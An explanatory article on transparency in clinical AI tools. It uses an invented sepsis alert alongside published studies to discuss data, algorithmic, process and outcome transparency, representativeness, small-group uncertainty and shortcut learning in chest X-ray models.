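# Data, algorithmic, process and outcome transparency in health care AI

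## How a clinical AI tool is built and who has to judge it

Transparency in health care artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people who use, buy or regulate a clinical AI tool, or receive care it influences, can find out what they need to know about it. Such tools draft clinical notes, help doctors read scans and warn staff that a patient may be getting worse. Some are widely used. By August 2025, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, counted 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, that used its current sepsis prediction model (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

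Writers on the ethics of clinical AI tools, including Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues in *Ethical Challenges and Evolving Strategies in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divide transparency into four kinds, covering a tool's data, algorithm, development process and outcomes (meaning its outputs). The division is easier to understand after seeing how a tool is built.

### An invented sepsis alert

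Suppose a company sells hospitals an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Hospitals want a warning because sepsis is hard to spot early and treatment works better the earlier it starts. The company and its alert are invented, but the parts come from real systems, mainly Epic's model and COMPOSER, a model built by researchers at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER in use.

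The company starts with the electronic records of past patients at 12 hospitals, which contain ages, diagnoses, pulse and blood pressure, laboratory results, medication and nurses' observations. Staff recorded these data in the course of care, not to train software. Ng, Kapur and colleagues (2022) complain in *The AI life cycle* that developers often use the most convenient data instead of the data that best fit the purpose.

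Next the company needs a label, the recorded result that the model will learn to predict. Billing codes for sepsis are unreliable, so the company writes a rule for deciding, from the record of each finished hospital stay, whether the patient had sepsis and at what hour it began. The rule that Boussina and colleagues applied required a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics and a rise of two or more points in a standard score of organ failure. Because a warning is useful only in advance, developers may also move the start of the label earlier. In the dataset behind *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026), the positive label begins six hours before the estimated onset.

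The choice of this rule can more than double the number of cases counted. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The definition most common in clinical research yielded 5,832 cases of sepsis, the one for public health surveillance 3,881, and the one used in American hospital quality reporting 2,366. Even small variations within a single definition can affect measured performance more than the choice of model does. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (2024), the weakest model under one variant outscored the strongest model under another.

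Any rule that requires cultures and antibiotics also misses patients whose infections no clinician suspected. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, which did not count untreated sepsis. A model trained on such a label learns, in part, to predict what doctors do.

Next, a program trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the scores for past patients are high where the label is positive and low where it is negative. Epic's current model consists of many small decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple tests. Each tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model uses 66 items of information, which Epic selected from 900 candidates. The software recalculates each patient's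 score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. The score is not a percentage. In the version that Dutta and colleagues studied, a score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent risk of sepsis.

### The threshold, the test and the message

A score has no effect until someone sets an alert threshold, the score at which the hospital alerts a nurse. Three measures describe the consequences of that choice. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the alert catches more patients with sepsis but interrupts staff more often.

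Positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, with the threshold at 25. Sensitivity was 62 percent and specificity 87.6 percent, but sepsis occurred in only 3.3 percent of the stays. Out of 1,000 such stays, about 33 involve sepsis, and the alert flags about 20 of those. It also flags about 120 of the 967 stays without sepsis. The positive predictive value was 14.5 percent, or roughly six false alerts for each true one.

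A hospital also cannot simply borrow another's threshold. Wong and colleagues studied Epic's model at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own past patients, and calculated the threshold that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

Before the invented alert goes live, the company tests it on patients whose records were not used in training, because a model can fit old cases closely and still do badly on new ones. The hospital can then carry out local validation, a test on its own patients. One way is to run the alert silently, with the software scoring patients in real time without showing staff the results. Dutta and colleagues did this for more than five months across nine hospitals. In San Diego, a team of physicians reviewed COMPOSER's silent alerts as they came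 in, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response.

A nurse sees the tool's output only after all these steps. In San Diego, a nurse who opens the chart of a patient above the threshold gets a message that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis, along with the main factors behind the model's prediction. The nurse can reply that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that a physician will be notified immediately. Nurses chose the last reply more than half the time. After a reply of "no infection suspected", the software pauses messages about that patient for eight hours.

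A large language model is a system that learns from vast amounts of text and generates text. A tool built on one can take free-text clinical notes and a written instruction (a prompt) as input, whereas the alert above takes mostly numbers and codes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding such a tool to COMPOSER. For patients with borderline scores, the tool searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it.

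### Who has to judge it

The clinician has the narrowest question, which is whether to act on this message, for this patient, now. There is little time to answer it, because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once, in the experience of Boussina and colleagues. Away from the bedside, clinicians want to know much more. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), an interview study from a European research network, lists what prospective users would ask a vendor about a tool: its purpose, what it adds to the best existing method, how accurate it is, what data went into it, how the vendor validated it, which features a particular prediction relied on, what its limits are, and how somebody might misuse it.

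A hospital committee has to decide whether to switch the alert on, and on what terms. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026) recommends that such a committee approve the intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses and the measures that staff will monitor afterward, all before deployment. The vendor may supply the technical documents, but the hospital remains responsible for the local decision. The recommendations collected in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) also call for the committee to examine whether the training data are representative. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (2025), from American radiology and medical physics societies, advises purchasers to check the labeling required by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to see which population the accuracy figures came from, but acknowledges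 that this information is not always readily available.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, is one of the bodies that judge clinical AI tools. For tools under its authority, it decides whether a company may market them for a stated use. It assesses whether the evidence supports the company's claim and whether the benefits justify the risks for patients in general, because it does not see individual patients or run the ward.

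Most accounts consider patients last, although the alert is about their health. For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils in one hospital network for about 20 minutes each. These advisers wanted to know when AI had a part in their care, and they expected a clinician to interpret its output and make the final decision. On a five-point scale, they gave an average rating of 4.48 to the statement that all patients should be informed about how AI is used in their care, and 1.38 to the idea of giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions. These ratings are a poor guide to the views of patients in general, because the group was small, almost entirely white and highly educated, and its members had already volunteered to advise a hospital. Stein and colleagues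 also conclude that a clinician who disagrees with an AI tool need not tell the patient so, but a few short interviews are weak support for that conclusion.

### Transparent to whom, and for what

Because four judges bring four questions to the alert, it makes little sense to ask only whether it is transparent. In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) treat transparency as a relation between the thing made transparent, an audience and a purpose. The relation holds when information is available (it exists), accessible (the audience can get it), understandable (the audience can grasp how it fits together) and relevant (it answers the audience's question).

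Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. If nobody at the invented company wrote down why it chose its rule for sepsis, nobody can get that information. A full account of how Epic developed its current model exists, and Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can read it, so a hospital committee has access that a patient lacks. A nurse who received the complete list of the model's parameters would have access to them but would not understand them. Even if the company clearly states the alert's average sensitivity across all adults, that figure does not answer the nurse's question about the person in the bed.

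Hayes and colleagues distinguish transparency from openness, which they regard as an attitude. An open company can release every document it has and still leave its readers confused, while a leak or an outside investigation can make a tool more transparent against its owner's wishes. Not every audience needs all the information, and Hayes and colleagues accept that a company may keep some of it from the public, provided that an agency with real enforcement powers can still examine it.

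If transparency depends on the audience and the purpose, a developer can choose an undemanding audience and an easy purpose, then declare its tool transparent. Hayes and colleagues partly address this weakness by fixing the purpose where ethics is at stake. Their "moral transparency" requires enough information for the audience to explain how the tool supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. A glossy summary of the sepsis alert would not meet this requirement if a committee could not tell from it whether the alert misses sepsis more often in some groups of patients than in others.

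### Disclosure and verification

Suppose the company's brochure says the tool was "trained on 12 hospitals". This is a disclosure, a statement that a developer supplies about its tool. It is easy to find and understand, and it gives relevant information to a committee worried that the model reflects the habits of a single hospital. But it doesn't prove anything, because the company could have written the same phrase if it had miscounted, or if one hospital had supplied nine-tenths of the records and the other eleven a handful each.

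Verification means checking a disclosed statement against something other than the developer's word. Here an auditor could count the hospitals in the training files and compare the result with the data agreements the hospitals signed. A hospital that only buys the alert cannot do this. Meeting the four conditions in Hayes and colleagues' account does not verify a statement either, since a false statement can be accessible, clear and relevant. Hayes and colleagues do expect information to become knowledge, which a false statement cannot, but someone reading a brochure cannot tell whether its statements are true.

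A buyer can check other claims. Epic reported that its current model, at a sensitivity of 60 percent, had a positive predictive value between 14 and 20 percent at the three health systems where it developed the model. Dutta and colleagues measured 20 percent on their own patients, and Wong and colleagues found between 13 and 26 percent at four other systems. Epic's figures held up fairly well, and readers can have some confidence in that because people outside the company took the measurements. Wong and colleagues urge each hospital that adopts the model to test it too. A hospital that did so with the invented alert would learn how well the alert works on the hospital's own patients, but would still have to trust the company's claim about the 12 hospitals.

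## The four kinds of transparency and where the division comes from

The brochure's phrase about 12 hospitals concerns data, one of four subjects on which the company could be open or silent. Weiner and colleagues, writing in the journal *PLOS Digital Health* in April 2025, define all four in one sentence. Applied to the invented sepsis alert, their definitions work like this:

- Data transparency is clarity about the sources of the data and how representative they are. The company would name the 12 hospitals, give the years the records cover, and describe the mix of ages, ethnic groups and illnesses in them.
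- Algorithmic transparency is insight into the model's structure and assumptions. The company would list the inputs, explain that the model is a collection of small decision trees, and state what the model takes for granted, for example that a laboratory value nobody measured was probably normal.
- Process transparency is disclosure of the development steps, including human interventions. The company would report who wrote the rule for deciding which past patients had sepsis, which candidate inputs the developers dropped, and what they changed after the silent trial.
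- Outcome transparency is an explanation of how the tool generates its results. When the alert flags a patient, the nurse would learn what pushed that patient's score over the threshold.

These definitions mix disclosure by a company with clarity and insight, which a reader may or may not gain. The simplest approach is to treat data, algorithmic and process transparency as disclosure, and then ask separately whether anyone can understand or check what the company disclosed. Weiner and colleagues head their passage with a call for "the ability to verify results", but none of the four definitions includes checking. The definitions also leave out how much of each kind is enough, and which kind matters most when a developer cannot supply them all.

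### Explainability and interpretability

Weiner and colleagues also define two related terms. Explainability is the ability to describe how a model reaches its conclusions, and interpretability is the extent to which people can understand cause and effect within the model. If entering a low blood pressure raises the score, that is cause and effect within the model. It does not show that low blood pressure caused the patient's infection, or that raising the pressure would cure it.

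A paper scoring sheet that adds one point for a fast pulse and one for a fever is interpretable because anyone can follow it from start to finish. A model made of thousands of decision trees is not interpretable, even though each tree is easy to read on its own, so its developers need another method to explain what it does. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) uses the term explainability for both interpretability by design and post hoc explanation, which explains an output after the model has produced it.

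Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022), in *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, distinguish explainability from interpretability by who does what. One person gives an explanation so that another can interpret the system, which makes explanations a means to interpretability. They also found that computer scientists disagree about the terms. Some use them interchangeably, some treat interpretability as the broader idea, and others treat explainability as the broader one. A hospital that asks a vendor for an "interpretable" tool might therefore get a simple scoring sheet or a very complicated model with a good explanatory leaflet. It would do better to say whether it wants a model that staff can follow or an explanation of each output.

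### From a workshop on bias to a health journal

Weiner and colleagues cite one source for the four kinds of transparency, Seymour's *Detecting Bias* (2018). In this paper, which is not about medicine, Seymour asks whether an algorithm has to be transparent to be fair. The paper appears in *Bias in Information, Algorithms, and Systems* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop held in Sheffield that March on bias in computer systems generally.

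In the abstract, Seymour breaks down the demand for transparency and examines "two of the options available", using human decision making as the benchmark. Seymour concludes that we should pursue transparent outcomes and that the quest for transparent algorithms is hopeless, because many of the most effective methods, such as neural networks (models made of layers of simple connected calculations), can have millions of variables, more than any person can understand. The abstract doesn't mention data transparency or process transparency.

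Weiner and colleagues base their list on Seymour's work, which prefers one kind of transparency and gives up on algorithmic transparency. They present all four kinds as parts of a single principle, but do not answer Seymour's case against transparent algorithms. If the kinds are options, a company can decline to describe its model and offer transparent outcomes instead. If they are parts of one principle, the company has to justify each kind it leaves out.

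A large neural network has so many variables that probably no one will ever read through it and understand it, but that doesn't justify withholding the list of inputs or the assumptions behind the model. *Contextual Trust* (2023) distinguishes three levels at which outsiders might see into a system. Functional transparency covers the general rules, such as a mathematical statement of the error that training is meant to reduce. Structural transparency comes from the source code and its documentation. Run transparency comes from logs of individual runs, which record the input data, the hardware and the result. A company could provide all three for a model with millions of variables, and a regulator would learn a lot from them even if nobody could explain why a particular patient scored 40.

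Kiseleva and colleagues reach a similar position through different reasoning. They argue that only the algorithm is technically opaque, so transparency rules should also cover the data and the actions of the people who build and use the tool. If the algorithm stays opaque after every reasonable effort, they would weigh that opacity against the tool's benefits, like any other medical risk.

Another reason to treat the kinds as parts of one principle is that they depend on one another. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) argues that an algorithmic process cannot be meaningfully transparent unless its data is transparent too. Suppose one of the alert's trees lowers the score whenever a patient has no lactate result (lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients). The rule is easy to read, but a hospital cannot judge it without knowing whether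 the 12 hospitals measured lactate in everyone or only in patients who already looked ill.

Other researchers support Seymour's comparison with human decision making. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Kiseleva and colleagues observe that nobody asks how a physician's brain arrived at a diagnosis. But the comparison can also be a reason to ask more of software. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms, under the right legal requirements, allow forms of scrutiny that human decisions do not. An investigator can give the sepsis alert the same record twice, changing only the patient's sex, and compare the scores, but cannot do this with a doctor. A standard borrowed from human decision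 making would not make use of this advantage.

### Other ways to divide the subject

Several writers divide transparency differently. *Transparency of What?* also lists four forms, but not the same four. In *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, Larsson and Heintz (2020) report a seven-part list from a 2019 study by Koene and others for the European Parliament's research service. The value-based framework mentioned above separates tracing and monitoring a system from explaining its decisions, and Kiseleva and colleagues divide transparency by audience.

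| Source | Its division | What it adds to the fourfold division |
|---|---|---|
| *Transparency of What?* | Use (the algorithm's goals and uses); data (sources, processing and quality); model (how it functions); decision (the rationale behind decisions) | The purpose of the tool |
| Larsson and Heintz, reporting Koene and others | Algorithms, data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence, usage | Goals and usage, and whether the tool complies with rules |
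| *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* | Traceability and monitoring of the system; explanation of why or how it reached a decision | Regular reporting, and notice to people that they are dealing with an algorithm |
| Kiseleva and colleagues | Insider (developers' own understanding); internal (developers to health professionals); external (health professionals to patients) | Who owes information to whom |

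The most serious omission from the fourfold division is intended use. The company might have built its alert to make nurses on adult wards take a second look at a patient, but a hospital short of beds could start using the score to decide who goes to intensive care. The training data, the model, its history and the explanation attached to each score would all be the same. All four kinds of transparency could be complete even though nobody had tested the tool for this use.

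Intended use also determines what counts as good performance. Six false alerts for each true one may be tolerable when a false alert leads only to a nurse's brief visit to the bedside, but the same ratio would be alarming in a rule for allocating intensive care beds.

A developer could describe a model's assumptions and development at length without stating plainly which patients the tool is for, who should act on it and what they should not use it to decide. A defender of the fourfold division could count the tool's purpose among those assumptions, or expect it to come up in any honest account of development, and perhaps it would. Other health writers list intended use separately. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* recommends transparent reporting of intended use, performance and known limitations, as well as of data and development.

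Patients gain the most from this addition. None of the four kinds requires anyone to tell a patient that AI was involved, which is the first thing the advisers interviewed by Stein and colleagues wanted to know. Kiseleva and colleagues would have the physician disclose this and explain what the tool is for, how accurate it was when it gained market authorization, how much it contributed to the decision, which of the patient's data it used, and whether the patient could get the same diagnosis or treatment without it. They point out that a physician can give this information even about the most opaque system. They compare it to prescribing a drug, where the doctor discusses the reasons and side effects but not the chemical formula.

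The division by audience complements the fourfold division, since each of the four kinds of information can be presented differently to different audiences. A hospital committee might receive facts about the training data as a table of ages and diagnoses, while a patient might receive a sentence about whether the data included people like her. Kiseleva and colleagues stress that each layer depends on the one before it. A physician cannot pass on information the developer never supplied, and the developer cannot supply information it does not have. The fourfold division takes for granted that the developer has the information. But a company that built its alert on a model bought from another firm may not know how that model was trained, even if it is willing to disclose it.

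Kemper and Kolkman (2018) argue in *Transparent to whom* that giving an audience information is also not enough if the audience cannot use it critically. They conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. For the sepsis alert, that audience would have to include someone at the hospital with the time and skill to question the brochure's claim about 12 hospitals.

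The fourfold division also covers little of what happens after a tool goes into use, a gap it shares with other frameworks. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* compared published frameworks for medical AI and found that all but one dealt with transparency in development and reporting, but only four dealt with it in surveillance after deployment. Process transparency can cover part of the gap if it includes later changes to the tool as well as its original development. It will not cover the rest, because a tool can deteriorate when the patients or the ward's habits change, even if nobody changes the tool.

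The fourfold division is better than the alternatives in one respect, because it gives human choices their own category. *Transparency of What?* has no such category, and neither does *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, which finds transparency problems at two levels, the handling of data and the "black box" of unexplained results. Under either scheme, a company could fully describe its data and model without mentioning that it had tried four definitions of sepsis and kept the one that gave the best figures.

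The labels are used inconsistently. Larsson and Heintz complain that only one of the seven items in Koene's list concerns algorithms in the strict sense, a finite series of steps for solving a class of problems, although the study's subject was "algorithmic transparency". Health writers are no more consistent. *Toward Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI for Social Media*, a review that covers health care, defines algorithmic transparency as clarity about how an algorithm produces its outputs, which Weiner and colleagues call outcome transparency. The review then extends the term to data sources and the criteria for judging whether an intervention works. Because usage varies this much, a promise of "algorithmic transparency" in a contract means very little unless the contract defines the term.

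### Three meanings of "outcome"

"Outcome" is the most confusing of the four terms because in medicine it normally means what happens to the patient. Weiner and colleagues use it that way when they hope that AI will "improve patient outcomes", but a few pages later they use "outcome transparency" to mean openness about how a tool generates its results. A hurried reader could think the phrase means publishing survival figures.

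When the sepsis alert flags a patient, the nurse may read that a fast pulse and falling blood pressure raised the score, which explains the alert's output. The hospital may know that the alert catches 62 percent of patients with sepsis, which measures its performance. Whether the patient received antibiotics sooner and survived is an outcome in the ordinary medical sense.

A good result on one of these points does not guarantee a good result on the others. The alert's explanation for flagging a patient might be accurate even though the patient turns out not to have sepsis. The alert might correctly flag another patient for reasons nobody can reconstruct. It might also be both correct and well explained, but arrive an hour after a doctor had started treatment and so make no difference to the patient.

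Explanations of single outputs also cannot reveal a pattern, because finding one requires comparing many results. If the alert tends to miss sepsis in one ethnic group, it produces no alert, and therefore no explanation, for the patients it misses. Larsson and Heintz similarly write that a supervisory agency with limited access struggles to detect structural discrimination when an algorithm's results are personal and scattered over many people.

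It is unclear which meaning Seymour intended. The abstract does not define transparent outcomes, and in a paper about fairness the phrase might well mean openness about how results differ across groups of people. Others were arguing for this kind of openness, including Chander. *The Racist Algorithm* calls for transparency of "inputs and results" instead of transparency in an algorithm's design, because an algorithm can be transparent and neutral on its face and still produce discriminatory results. If Seymour's outcomes were closer to Chander's results, the term changed meaning when the health literature adopted it, and Seymour's preference for transparent outcomes does not support explaining individual outputs.

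The fourfold division has no obvious place for measured accuracy and effects on patients. It is clearest to call these "performance results" and keep "outcome transparency" for explanations of outputs. The word "outcome" is also ambiguous because statisticians use it for what a model predicts, which for the sepsis alert is the label.

### Sorting the hard cases

Many facts about a tool seem to belong to two or three kinds of transparency, but most can be classified by what they describe. Statements about the records used to build the tool belong to data transparency. Statements about how the finished tool works for every patient belong to algorithmic transparency, and statements about what people did or decided along the way belong to process transparency. An account of one particular output belongs to outcome transparency, while a count of right and wrong outputs is a performance result.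 A sentence that describes two of these things can be split into two statements.

Suppose a tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays was trained on images that three radiologists labelled. The labels are part of the training data, so disclosing the radiologists' qualifications and how often they disagreed is data transparency. Labelling can seem to belong under human intervention instead, and Weiner and colleagues do list the subjectivity of annotators among the sources of bias in development. Process transparency covers the company's decision to settle disagreements by majority vote rather than throw out the disputed images, and its reasons for doing so. If the company's brochure says only that the images were "labelled by expert radiologists", the company has disclosed a little about the data but not how it handled disagreements or why.

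Information about the alert threshold divides in the same way. The score at which the sepsis alert fires, 25, is algorithmic information because it describes the tool in operation. Who chose 25, and why, is process information. The share of sepsis cases that the alert catches at 25 is a performance result. The vendor may not be the right party to ask about the threshold, because the right threshold differs between hospitals and a sensible hospital will choose its own. A hospital that does so becomes, in a small way, one of the tool's developers, and it needs to keep a record of its choice.

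A ranking of the inputs that matter most overall is a form of algorithmic transparency, even though it says something about where scores come from, because it describes the model's behavior across all patients. Lactate might top the ranking, for example, but that would not help a nurse understand the score of a patient whose lactate nobody has measured. A developer usually calculates the ranking by running the model on a particular set of patients. A hospital with different patients might get a different order from the same model, so the developer should say whose records it used.

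Figures about groups need equal care. The proportion of women in the training records describes the data, while the alert's sensitivity among women is a performance result. The company cannot infer that sensitivity from the proportion, because a model may do badly for a group that its training data represent well, for example if the illness produces less distinctive signs in that group.

The last case concerns the patient's own record. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) distinguishes the data used to train a model from the user data that a system handles while it runs, and the phrase "data transparency" can blur the two. A blood pressure reading that helped determine one output belongs with the explanation of that output, and can be the most useful part of it. Suppose a nurse typed 81 when the monitor showed 118. An explanation that cites low blood pressure would correctly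 describe why the software produced its output, even though the patient's blood pressure wasn't low. Staff can find the mistake only if they can see the number the software used.

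## Data transparency: sources and representativeness

The description "trained on 12 hospitals" is not enough for a committee to judge whether the hypothetical sepsis alert suits its own wards. The committee also needs to know which hospitals supplied the data, which of their patients the records cover, and how the company decided who had sepsis. A full disclosure of the data covers eight subjects.

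| Subject | What the company would state | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The name, size and type of each hospital, and how many records it supplied | A model built in city teaching hospitals may do badly in a small rural one |
| Dates | The first and last admissions in the records | Tests, treatments and the patients themselves change over time |
| Equipment | The monitors and laboratory devices, or the scanners for an imaging tool | Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin |
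| Inclusion and exclusion | The rules for choosing patients, such as adults only or stays longer than a day | Patients whom the developers excluded may still turn up on the ward |
| Composition | Counts by age, sex, ethnic group and illness | The buyer can compare them with its own patients |
| Missing values | How often each item is missing, for whom, and what the developers put in its place | Gaps may be more common in some groups than in others |
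| Labels | The rule, or the people, that decided which patients had sepsis | The model learns whatever errors the labels contain |
| Permissions | Ethics approval, consent or a waiver of consent, and any limits on use | The patients may never have agreed to this use |

Some of these facts are most useful in combination. A list of hospitals and a count of patients by ethnic group are each informative, but only a breakdown by both would show whether nearly all the Black patients came from one hospital. If they did, the model's predictions for Black patients could reflect that hospital's practices rather than characteristics of the patients.

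### Datasheets and the STANDING Together recommendations

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a standard document for datasets, modelled on the sheet that comes with every electronic component and lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet is a set of questions in seven parts, which cover why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, which uses suit it, how it is distributed, and who maintains it. Several questions cover whether the people in the data knew about the collection, whether they consented, and whether they can withdraw their consent.

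Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also want people to write the answers by hand, because one aim is to make a dataset's creators think about what they are doing. An early draft had a separate part on legal and ethical matters, but product teams tended to avoid it. Gebru and colleagues therefore moved the ethical questions into the other parts and, on lawyers' advice, replaced questions about legal compliance with questions of fact.

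Datasheets disclose information about a dataset, but their inventors state that they do not prove what it contains. The idea has lasted, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations keep a registry of training datasets and admit only those with a datasheet.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer et al., 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, which apply the same approach to health data, with more attention to who might be harmed. Eighteen are for the people who assemble a dataset. These people should report which groups are in it, which are missing and why, and what proportion of patients have their ethnicity or another attribute recorded as "unknown" or "other". They should also say whether patients reported these attributes themselves, and whether gaps or measurement errors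 affect some groups more than others. If they are unsure whether a limitation matters, they should disclose it.

The other 11 recommendations are for those who build or test a tool with the data. Before testing, they should name the groups that might fare worse, and afterward they should report the tool's performance in each one. They should also explain any difference between the dataset's purpose and the tool's. A dataset from a clinical trial, for instance, contains only people who met the trial's entry rules.

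More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, 194 of whom voted in the first of three online rounds. The voting was a weak filter, because an item was removed only if at least 75 percent voted to exclude it, and none was. A meeting of 26 people later removed three items and added one. Alderman and colleagues concede that tired respondents may have accepted items without much thought. The process shows that many informed people think these disclosures are worthwhile, but it did not test whether the disclosures make tools safer.

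Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, report that the British and Australian device regulators and Britain's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations, which Laws helped write. Laws and Cockburn also admit that following the recommendations in full may be expensive and that developers still lack templates and operating guidance.

### Representative of whom?

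"Representative" is meaningful only in relation to a named target population, which for a buyer is its own patients. Gebru and colleagues ask whether a sample represents the larger set from which it came, while Alderman and colleagues ask whether the data represent the people on whom the tool will be used. If the invented company drew a random sample from its 12 city hospitals, it could truthfully answer yes to the first question, even if the buyer were a rural hospital whose patients are 15 years older on average.

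Even a very large dataset can represent one population well and another poorly. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The study used every available digitized slide from routine diagnosis, so the collection should represent Mount Sinai's own tissue samples well, but it does not match the city's population. Among patients whose race or ethnicity was known, 43.7 percent were White and 8.9 percent Asian, compared with 30.7 and 15.1 percent of New Yorkers.

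Even that comparison is uncertain, because the records gave no usable race or ethnicity for 49,822 patients, about 19 percent of the total. Depending on how many of them were White, the White share of all patients could be from 35 to 55 percent, and even the low end is above the city's share. The Asian share could be from 7 to 27 percent, so the data do not show whether the collection has too few Asian patients, and readers could not see this uncertainty in a composition table that left out the unknowns.

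The racial makeup of patients differs widely between hospitals. In the three large chest X-ray collections that researchers used in a study of race, described below, Black patients made up 19, 6 and 44 percent of patients, so no single training set could match all three.

Matching on age, sex and race is also not enough. In the first of those collections, from a Boston hospital, 60.5 percent of the frontal images came from portable machines. Staff bring these machines to patients too ill to go to the X-ray room. An outpatient clinic with the same mix of ages and ethnic groups would have very different images. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) attributes the frequent failure of chest X-ray models in new places to differences in equipment, imaging procedures, disease rates and labelling habits. Its research team had earlier found in Thailand that adapting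 a model to local patients closed much of the performance gap.

### When a group is too small to measure

Suppose the company tests its sepsis alert on 10,000 patients whose mix exactly matches that of the buyer's patients. One minority group makes up 4 percent of the test patients, or 400 people. Of these, 20 people (5 percent) develop sepsis and the alert detects 16, so its sensitivity in the group is 80 percent.

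With so few cases, chance has a large effect on that figure. If the alert had missed two more patients, sensitivity would have been 70 percent. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 percent interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share *p*, the number of cases *n*, and *z* = 1.96:

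(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 58 to 92 percent, so the alert might be missing anywhere from one in twelve to two in five of the septic patients in this group. If sepsis is as common among all 10,000 patients as in this group, and the alert catches 400 of the 500 cases, the overall sensitivity is also 80 percent, but its interval is narrower, from 76 to 83 percent.

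Narrowing the group's interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 246 cases of sepsis. At a sepsis rate of 5 percent, the test set would need 4,920 members of the group. If the group must remain 4 percent of the whole, the company needs a test set of 123,000 patients.

Recruiting extra members of the group would be much cheaper. The test set would then no longer match the buyer's population, and the company would have to reweight its results before quoting an overall figure, but it would know far more about the group. Gebru and colleagues allow for this in their datasheet, where they ask creators to explain why a sample is not representative and suggest wider coverage as one possible reason.

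Groups this small occur in real research. One collection of brain scans in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026) included only 84 Black participants, 5.2 percent of the total, which, according to the paper, limits the reliability of its results on race. Alderman and colleagues ask developers to report uncertainty along with performance in each group. A composition table should give the number of people in each group and how many of them have the disease, so that readers can estimate this uncertainty in advance.

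### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Even when a dataset has a suitable mix of patients, a model can learn shortcuts from it. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one source and of uninfected patients from another. A model could then separate the two groups perfectly using any consistent difference between the sources, even the style of lettering on the film.

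DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays to see what the models had learned. The images of uninfected patients came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and those of infected patients came from 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Valencia, Spain. Performance dropped in the same way for simpler models, and when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

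X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between an infected patient's image and an uninfected patient's image, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell almost 300-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in infected patients' images, also raised the predicted odds. Differences between sources had become a large part of how the models predicted COVID-19, although nobody had trained them to identify an image's source.

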